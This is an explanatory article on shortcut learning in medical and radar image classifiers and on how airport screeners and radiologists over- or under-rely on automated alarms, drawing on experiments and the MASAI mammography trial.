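Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so a model could tell the sick from the healthy by any difference between the collections, even in the lettering on the images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), using 408 positive X-rays from scientific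 articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a US hospital. The models did well on unseen images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

Heat maps suggested that the models relied on the small markers that show which side of the body is left or right. To check, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the model gave the negative patient by about a million, a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the collection of positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. The models had probably learned some real signs of disease too, but the researchers attributed only a minority of the models' performance to those signs. DeGrave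 told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

One response is to check the data for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one suspected shortcut. In these tests, sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method cannot rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

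Radar researchers met the same problem earlier. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes recorded along a flight path into a picture of the ground. For more than 25 years, software that identifies vehicles in these pictures has mainly been tested on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now score about 99% on it. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that the training and test images shared the same background clutter, so a program could score highly by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traced part of this reliance on the background to the relative brightness of vehicle and background, but large networks still learned the background after the researchers varied that ratio.

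The problem persists in newer data and models. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames still named the absent vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. He repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a larger set with 40 civilian vehicle types in several landscapes:

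| What the network saw | Familiar landscapes | New landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 30.8% |

The columns come from separately trained networks, and random guessing would score 2.5%. In new landscapes, the background misled the network, which did better without it. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, although its score on whole images was almost the same.

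Shaya also tested the network on vehicles that the training data did not show at the viewing angle in use. When the nearest angle in the training data was 45 degrees away, the network identified those vehicles correctly only 9% of the time, and it labeled 89.5% of their images as vehicle types that it had seen at the tested angle. An operator would see the name of a known vehicle, with no warning about the missing training data. Because the viewing angle is always recorded, Shaya proposes that software compare it with the angles in the training data and refer the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

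### Telling a hidden signal from a hidden shortcut

A flagged scan looks normal to the reviewer whether the model has detected invisible disease or an invisible quirk of the scanner, so the reviewer can't tell by looking which it is. A good score on new images from the same source doesn't help either, because a model that relies on the quirk can score well on those too.

Separating the two takes tests on many cases, and each test has a blind spot.

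| Test | Sign of a shortcut | How a model can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| New sites | Performance falls at places absent from the training data | The shortcut exists there too |
| Masking | The model still works with the target covered, or fails with only the target visible | The misleading cue also lies inside the target |
| Matched controls | Performance falls when cases and controls are alike in age, scanner and so on | Researchers did not match the feature that matters |
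| Repeat scans | The same patient gets a different score on another machine | The model responds to a lasting trait of the patient |
| Later outcomes | Flagged patients develop the disease no more often than others | The model detects an ordinary risk factor, such as age |

DeGrave and colleagues showed how testing a model at a new site can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex as well at unfamiliar hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women have a disease everywhere, a model that merely detects sex will keep some of its accuracy at any new site.

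REDMOD has partly passed some of these tests. It correctly cleared about 81% of 539 patients from several other hospitals and 87.5% of the 80 in the public collection, according to BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*. Those results measure its false alarm rate at new sites, but not its hit rate. Caution about the hit rate is reasonable because REDMOD's AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for an earlier model by Mukherjee and colleagues that was tested on a smaller and less varied set of 155 patients and 265 controls (*Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection*).

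The model also uses only the pancreas and masks the rest of the image, so lettering at the edge cannot affect it. Scanner settings and reconstruction software still can, because they change the texture of every organ. Running the same calculation on the spleen would help to rule this out. If spleen texture predicted pancreatic cancer equally well, the signal would probably not come from a tumour.

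BMJ Group says that the researchers matched controls to patients by age, sex and scan date, yet the groups' average ages were 64 and 69. The pancreas changes with age, so age could account for some of the signal, though it is unlikely to account for most of it. If ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, a five-year difference would give an AUC of only about 0.64 from age alone.

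Diabetes is a more serious candidate, since it often appears in the years before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer and is not among the matched features. A model that partly detected diabetes would perform well on a test with mostly non-diabetic controls. It would do worse in a clinic where every patient has diabetes, which is where its developers plan to use it.

When patients were scanned again some months later, REDMOD gave the same answer 90–92% of the time, so random noise is an unlikely explanation. Its hit rate also barely depended on how long before diagnosis the scan was taken. It was 75% in the first and second years before diagnosis and 68% earlier than that. Either slow early disease or a lasting trait that raises the risk of cancer would produce this pattern.

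AI-PACED, a study now open at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, will follow people aged 50 to 85 with new diabetes and a high risk score. One group will have CT scans at the start, after six months and after a year, and researchers will check medical records for cancer for up to three years, according to the National Cancer Institute. They will compare the software with routine radiology reports and count the follow-up procedures that false alarms cause. Because all the participants have diabetes, the study could show whether REDMOD flags diabetics indiscriminately. But it is too small to establish a hit rate. *Screening to improve early detection of pancreatic cancer in high-risk adults* gives an expected enrolment of 100. At a three-year risk of 3%, about three participants would develop cancer, and some of those may have chosen a group without scans.

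## How operators respond to alarms they cannot check

In 2001, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting on a system's alarm, and reliance, which is treating a case as safe when the system gives no alarm. People who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore true ones. This loss of compliance is called the cry-wolf effect, and it is the subject of a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

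When targets are rare, operators who distrust a detector's alarms often still trust its silence. Most alarms are false and almost every silence is right, so an operator screening bags with only experience to go on learns from both that the next bag is probably harmless. The operator then lets through the bombs that the detector found as well as the ones it missed.

### Ignored alarms and unquestioned silence at the checkpoint

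Huegli and colleagues measured both errors in their 2022 simulation with airport screeners. They analysed the results of 98 people, each of whom judged 384 X-ray images. Sixteen of the images (4.2%) contained a bomb built into a laptop or another device, such as a water kettle, which hid the wires and detonator. One group had no detector and saw the electronics in separate trays. The other two groups had a detector, and one saw the electronics in trays while the other saw them inside packed bags.

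The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and 34 harmless images, a false alarm rate of about 9%. So 12 of its 46 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of 26%, or 27% if calculated from the rounded rates. Of the 338 images it did not flag, 334 contained no bomb. The researchers told the screeners the hit rate and false alarm rate, and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

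| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners ignored | 87% | 92% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Combined, these figures mean that the screener and detector together found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags. The detector alone would have found 75%.

The screeners dismissed a far larger share of the false alarms than of the true ones, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The images helped them tell the two apart, but not well enough to justify clearing a bag. In the group with packed bags, about 17% of the images that screeners cleared despite an alarm contained a bomb, against 4.2% of all images. The ratio matters more than the percentages because it hardly depends on how common bombs are. If bombs were much rarer, a bag cleared despite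 an alarm would still be nearly five times as likely to contain one as a randomly chosen bag.

Over-reliance on the absence of an alarm, which Huegli and colleagues blame for the misses in the last row of the table, is probably only part of the explanation. Many of the unflagged bombs were also very hard to see. The group without a detector could not over-rely on one, yet it found fewer bombs than the 54% found by the aided group with trays. For packed bags, the two causes cannot be separated, because no group judged packed bags without a detector.

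The screeners also filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the detector. Their answers did not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance, so an airport could not use the questionnaire to find out which screeners ignore alarms.

The experiment took place at a single airport, and bombs appeared in it far more often than they do in real screening. At work, screeners see almost no true alarms apart from the test images that airports insert, so they might dismiss alarms even more readily than they did in the experiment.

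### When screeners can recognise the bomb

Screeners did better in earlier experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) and by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), which used bombs that were not hidden inside electronics. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) summarises the 2020 study, which compared three simulated detectors. A detector's benefit depended on its reliability and on how well screeners did unaided. Screeners complied less when bombs were hard to recognise, a pattern that appeared again two years later with trays and packed bags.

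Screeners did much better in the most recent experiment. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners whose detector had the same 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate. Together, screener and detector found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Even if the screeners accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed.

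One likely reason is that the wires and detonators were visible. Another is that bombs made up 12% of the images, so 48 of the detector's 80 alarms (60%) were right, compared with 26% in the 2022 study. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which mattered more.

The 2025 experiment also tested what happens when an alarm points at the wrong thing. The detector looked only for explosives, but some bags contained a gun or a knife. One group of screeners got false alarms only on harmless bags, another got them only on bags with a weapon outside the red frame, and a further group got a mixture. Screeners who got misplaced alarms missed knives more often, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners checked the frame, found nothing and stopped searching.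 They expect the effect to be larger at a real checkpoint, where weapons are rarer.

### Looking up the raw data

A screener's image only partly shows whether an alarm is correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested the two extremes, with no further information and with a perfect check. In four experiments, a total of 256 students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system flagged 80% of faulty containers of finished product and 40% of sound ones. The students had to send faulty containers for rework while also ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct.

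In the first experiment, the students had no information except the alarm. When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, they acted on nearly all of them. When only 10% were correct, they acted on about 16% by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all.

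Ignoring every alarm was a sensible way to earn points, because a miss and a false alarm carried the same penalty. Acting on a random selection of alarms was a worse strategy. If 30% of alarms are right and a student acts on a random 30% of them, the student will be correct in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues think the students who mixed their responses were reluctant to disregard alarms altogether. The strategy that scored best in the experiment could be disastrous in a real plant, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

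In the second experiment, students could check an alarm by opening an image of the heat distribution in the container. The image always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. Students in that group made the correct decision after an alarm 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were 70% reliable. The students with more reliable alarms acted without checking more often.

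Checking alarms reduced the number of chemical orders students completed. Among students whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 for those who couldn't. The third experiment nearly doubled the time needed for a check, to about 14 seconds, but students checked only slightly less. Adding a third task in the fourth experiment reduced checking much more. Students whose alarms were 10% reliable now ignored most of them, although they could still find the correct answer with a few clicks.

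A heavier workload also made the students less likely to check the system's all-clear signals. When 93% of these signals were right, the students checked about 40% of them in the second experiment and about 9% in the fourth, where the workload was heavier.

The participants were students who risked little by being wrong, and they had a check that never failed, which few real operators have. Comparing the experiments is still useful because the alarms were equally unreliable in all of them. Access to better information made people take unreliable alarms seriously, but lack of time undid much of the benefit. A swab test could lose its benefit in the same way if a busy checkpoint has no staff to carry it out.

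### Why people do worse than the aid they are using

False alarms do not fully explain why people use detectors poorly. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) removed the problem of rare targets by making both answers equally likely, and still found that people underused a good aid. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in random patterns, and an automated aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and participants learned the correct answer after every image.

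Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with several mathematical models of how two judges could combine their opinions. They measured performance by sensitivity, written d′, which describes how well someone separates two kinds of case regardless of any general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing. Participants working alone had a d′ of about 2, and the aid had a d′ of 3. If two judges make independent errors and report how strong their evidence is, the best possible combination has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Converting these values into percentages gives the following comparison.

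| Who decides | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Participant alone | about 84% |
| Participant with the aid | about 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best use of the aid's blue-or-orange verdict | about 95% |
| Best use of the aid's verdict and its strength | about 96% |

The aid helped, but participants would have done better by copying its answer every time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was, which participants could have used to decide when to defer to it. They improved no more with the number than without it. Awarding points for correct answers also made little difference.

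The most plausible account, according to Bartlett and McCarley, is that people do adjust to the aid, but not enough. A person who has to say yes or no needs some threshold for how much evidence to demand. After the aid says yes, the threshold should fall, and after it says no, the threshold should rise. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the evidence should be at least

(1 − p)/p

times as likely to occur with a target as without one, where p is the probability of a target given the aid's verdict. The participants moved their thresholds in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

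The same formula shows what an ideal screener would have done in the 2022 baggage experiment. With no detector, p is 4.2%. If a missed bomb is no worse than an unnecessary search, the screener should call a bag dangerous only if the image looks at least 23 times as likely for a bag with a bomb as for a harmless one. An alarm raises p to 26% and lowers this threshold to about 3, so even an ideal screener would not accept every alarm. If the detector stays silent, the threshold rises to about 84. If a missed bomb is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary search, the threshold after an alarm falls to about 0.03. The screener should then clear the bag only if the image is very strong evidence that it is harmless, and an ordinary-looking laptop is not strong enough.

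Soldiers face a similar problem with combat identification aids, which send a radio query to a target and wait for a coded reply. The aid identifies a target as a friend if it replies and otherwise leaves it "unknown", since it could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands simulated this task with 24 participants in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those participants adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than the others did, but Bartlett and McCarley list the study among several in which people shifted their thresholds less than they should have. Telling operators how often an alarm is right takes little effort and seems to help, but the airport screeners had that information too and still ignored about half of the true alarms.

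Later experiments have repeated the main finding. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) found that people searching luggage for threats did not make the best use of an aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley varied the aid's accuracy. An aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, but one that was right 60% of the time did not.

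### Whether the operator should be able to overrule an alarm

After their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues recommended that screeners send every bag that sets off an explosives alarm to a further search, in which staff swab it for traces of explosive or open it. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had already suggested this in 2018, and the 2025 study repeats the advice, even though its screeners did well. Screeners would no longer be able to clear an alarm by looking at the image, but they would still inspect every image for anything the detector had missed.

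A veto can only cancel alarms, so it can reduce false alarms but never add a detection. A person raises the hit rate only by finding targets the machine did not flag. The 2022 results allow a rough estimate of how three possible rules would have performed, assuming that a search always finds the bomb and that screeners keep inspecting the other images as carefully as before.

| Rule | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags | False alarms searched, of 34 |
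|---|---|---|---|
| Screener can overrule alarms | 54% | 39% | 3–4 |
| Staff search every alarmed bag, and nobody inspects the other images | 75% | 75% | 34 |
| Staff search every alarmed bag, and screeners inspect the other images | 85% | 80% | 34 |

The last rule finds the most bombs, and in packed bags it finds twice as many as the first. It also sends about ten times as many false alarms to the next stage. (Screeners stopped some harmless bags that had raised no alarm as well, 9% of them with trays and 3% with packed bags, and the last rule would keep those searches.)

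The value of the extra searches depends on how rare bombs are. Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb, and screeners behave like the group with packed bags. For every million bags, removing the veto would add about 83,000 searches and catch 0.4 more bombs, or roughly 200,000 searches for each additional bomb. At five minutes a search, that is about ten years of work for one person. An airline would probably accept that much work to save a full aircraft. But the result does not apply to every kind of alarm. A hospital might well refuse a similar number of unnecessary biopsies, because a biopsy can injure the patient.

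Better detectors leave staff with fewer harmless bags to search. Hättenschwiler and colleagues put the false alarm rates of the detectors then in use at 6% to 20%. At 20%, staff would have to search one in five harmless bags. Huegli and colleagues expected newer CT baggage scanners to get below 5%, and in the 2025 paper they judged that existing staff could search every alarmed bag at such rates.

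The people who carry out the searches will also find that nearly every alarm is false. A swab or an open bag gives them better information than the image gives the screener. But the students in the chemical plant had better information too, and they stopped using it when they had too much else to do. Removing the screener's veto may therefore only move the cry-wolf effect to the search table unless the airport provides enough staff.

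Manzey and colleagues reached a similar recommendation for alarms in general. If operators cannot check alarms and more than half are correct, they will act on nearly all of them, so designers might as well automate the response. If fewer are correct and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, operators should have binding orders to act. Airline pilots already work this way when their collision-avoidance system signals them to climb or descend.

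Graded alarms, which distinguish likely targets from doubtful ones, are a possible compromise because they let operators spend their time on the alarms most worth checking. Wiczorek and Manzey proposed them in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* because ignoring alarms harms safety and checking every alarm reduces productivity. Results from several laboratories are mixed, and the dot experiments give reason to doubt that grading helps, given the participants who disregarded the strength of the aid's evidence. Graded alarms would be more likely to help if each grade came with a fixed instruction, such as a swab for a doubtful alarm and a full search for a likely one.

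The strongest reason to keep a person at the screen is that they can notice threats the detector misses. An explosives detector does not look for guns or knives, and it misses some bombs that a trained screener can recognise. An airport keeps this protection if it removes the screener's veto over alarms but still has the screener inspect every image. Under alarm-only screening, nobody sees the image of a bag that raised no alarm, so each kind of threat needs its own detector, and nobody can notice a threat for which no detector exists.

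Even when staff inspect an alarmed bag, their search can be too narrow. A screener who no longer has a say over the bag has less reason to study the rest of its image, and a colleague may swab the laptop for explosives, get a negative result, and hand the bag back with a knife still in it. Searching the whole bag would prevent this, but every false alarm would then require a longer search.

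## Automation bias in reading medical images

Radiologists can often check an AI's advice about a mammogram (a breast X-ray) by looking at the image. Many breast tumours are visible to a trained eye, unlike the early pancreatic cancers that only software picks up. Yet in experiments, experienced readers given wrong advice missed cancers they had found without it.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. Too much reliance on the software leads to errors of omission, in which the radiologist misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, in which the radiologist acts on a wrong mark or suggestion, for example by calling a healthy woman back for a biopsy.

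### Wrong advice from a supposed AI

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing and categorising breast findings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes the set-up. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, although the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

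| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital with a very accurate AI might not notice how much its staff differ in their ability to resist a wrong suggestion. The figure for the most experienced group comes from only five people. The results only compare ratings made with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without AI advice.

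False marks had a similar effect in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in artery walls), once with AI marks and once without. Where the AI's finding was false, inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark and in seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

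### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI from Lunit on ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes, then the same 60 six weeks later with the AI. The AI marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

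The researchers chose the cases so that many of the AI's results would be wrong. The AI correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It also falsely marked 14 mammograms of healthy women and correctly left 6 others unmarked. The correct answers came from biopsy results or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% unaided (ten cancers) to 39% with the AI (five or six). Their eyes also paused less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second with the AI compared with 0.47 unaided. That is only about one pause fewer in a 30-second reading, which seems too small a change to explain the drop in hit rate. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

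The readers did not make more errors of commission with the AI. On healthy women's mammograms with false marks, the median share they correctly cleared (specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these images, with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to call this woman back when they worked unaided, but two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

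The readers may instead have become less willing to call women back in the second round, when all ten used the AI. That would also have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. A control group that read the images twice without AI would have separated the two explanations. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in the eye-tracking data, the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which is some evidence against a general change. Their pauses also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues report this change in the cases with false marks, but AuntMinnie reports it in the cases with missed cancers.

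*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found the same combination in another test set with many cancers. AI support lowered the radiologists' hit rate by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%, and they spent 38% less time on each case. False marks had a different effect in other experiments. *The message matters* cites several in which they led people to raise more false alarms, as they did among the inexperienced readers of brain scans.

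AI support can also direct attention usefully. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI marks the right place, but it could make a tumour elsewhere easier to miss. Attention may not narrow with every kind of image, since *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* found that readers of chest X-rays looked at more of the lungs when the software's marks were visible.

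### The MASAI trial

AI support improved screening in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. The trial compared this double reading with a procedure based on Transpara, a learned model that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk.

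In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9 for risk, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the top tenth. The software marked suspicious spots only on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to switch them on at the end of their reading. They were also told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

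*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening round or within two years.

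| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening in 44% fewer readings and called back about the same share of healthy women. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

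The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard. The hit rate is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more, including slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. The remaining difference may be due to cancers found a round early, harmless cancers, or chance. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes harmless cancers a less likely explanation. According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina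 Lång, who leads the trial, plans to follow the women through the next screening round.

Results elsewhere are mostly similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which radiologists chose when to use an AI viewer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without, and that the detection rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Neither programme assigned women to AI at random.

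Studies of AI support have produced conflicting results where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection by 13.8% in a Korean study. AuntMinnie reported in 2026 that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit in the United States.

### Why the experiments and the trials can both be right

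AI support can make radiologists miss more of the cancers it fails to mark and still help them find more cancers overall. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses, L the loss in the radiologists' hit rate on those cancers, and G the gain on the cancers that it marks. The overall change in hit rate is

(1 − m)G − mL.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, L was 32 percentage points and the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so m was 35%. To break even, AI support would have had to add 17 points on the cancers it marked. Screening software misses a smaller share. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. If m is 10%, a gain of less than 4 points is enough.

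That estimate is too favorable to the software because it leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. Transpara gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. If those rates applied to MASAI's control group, about 23% of all cancers would not get the top score, and the break-even gain would be about 10 points. But only 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so automation bias can't reduce radiologists' detection of the others as much.

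The trials therefore don't show that radiologists in clinics resist automation bias. Radiologists who see that the AI is almost always right may trust it more when it flags nothing than readers did in an experiment where it often erred, so L could be larger in practice. MASAI also changed several things at once, including how many radiologists read each image, so it cannot isolate the effect of the AI's advice on a radiologist's judgment.

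To get better evidence, Lång and her colleagues are running Transpara on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists read without seeing a score, and comparing performance on high-risk and low-risk images. If radiologists who saw a low score missed a larger share of the cancers in low-risk images than those who saw no score, that would be automation bias in routine screening. The comparison needs care because the control group also differed in having two readers per image.

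Radiologists have few chances to notice such errors. At the rates in MASAI, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see 35 to 40 women with cancer. The AI would give perhaps four to nine of them less than its top score, and some of those cancers would be found only months or years later.

A software update can also change the balance. If the marks add 5 points on the cancers the AI finds and subtract 32 on those it misses, support becomes harmful once the AI misses more than about 14% of cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an editorial that even experienced colleagues might overlook such a change. Hall reports that she recommended that every institution regularly test its AI on images representative of its own patients.

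### Reading first and changing the threshold

One remedy is to let radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared this procedure with showing the computer's marks from the start. Participants who searched first, then saw the marks and confirmed or changed their answer, missed fewer cancers in total and raised no more false alarms. The results did not support Du-Crow and colleagues' earlier objection that people might search carelessly if they knew that marks would follow. Letting participants decide whether to look at the marks worked less well.

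Searching the image before seeing the AI's marks made people miss more cancers when the marks were correct. They missed 11%, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks immediately. This matters more as the AI improves. If it marks 90% of cancers correctly, a detection rate 5 percentage points lower on those would cancel out a rate 45 points higher on the rest. Reading first is most useful when the AI is mediocre or nobody knows how accurate it is. The radiologists in MASAI also read before seeing the marks, but no group in the trial saw the marks first, so we can't tell from its results whether the delay helped. The risk score was visible throughout, so a low score could still have influenced the radiologists before they looked at the images.

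A lower alarm threshold might also reduce errors of omission. Taib and colleagues found that readers dismissed many false marks but missed many unmarked cancers, so they advise developers to prioritize reducing misses over reducing false marks. They also advise limiting the number of marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. Lowering the threshold adds marks, so achieving both goals requires a more accurate model. The advice suits experienced readers best, because false marks strongly influenced the inexperienced readers of brain scans.

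MASAI took the opposite approach, partly to keep marks from disturbing the reading. The software could not mark about 70% of the mammograms, whatever it found in them. Unmarked images were therefore common, and for these the radiologist had to rely on the risk score and their own search.

### Practising with wrong advice

Warnings and training target the radiologist rather than the display. Dratsch suggested teaching radiologists how the system reasons, making them feel accountable for their decisions, and showing them how probable the AI considers each answer. The evidence for displaying this kind of information is mixed. People who judged coloured dots gained nothing from seeing how strong the aid's evidence was. In another study, heat maps reduced biased readings, but about one in five manipulated cases still misled the reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

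Experiencing a system's failures may reduce automation bias more than being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), using a simulated process-control task in which an aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The training did not stop every participant from following a false diagnosis. The experiment had only 24 participants, and checking a valve reading is easier than deciding whether a faint shadow is a tumour. Radiologists could practise on mammograms that the AI is known to have misread, which would show them more of its errors in an afternoon than they might see in a year of screening.

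### Adding a second reader

A second radiologist helps most if the first one's mistake does not influence them. In the MASAI trial, the second reader of a high-risk mammogram could see the first reader's assessment and the AI's score and marks, so one wrong suggestion from the AI could affect both readers. Only mammograms with a high AI score got a second reading, so if the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the image.

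*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which the AI gives the first opinion and a radiologist the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI as if it came from a human. Radiologists thus seem more willing to overrule software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged too many healthy women.

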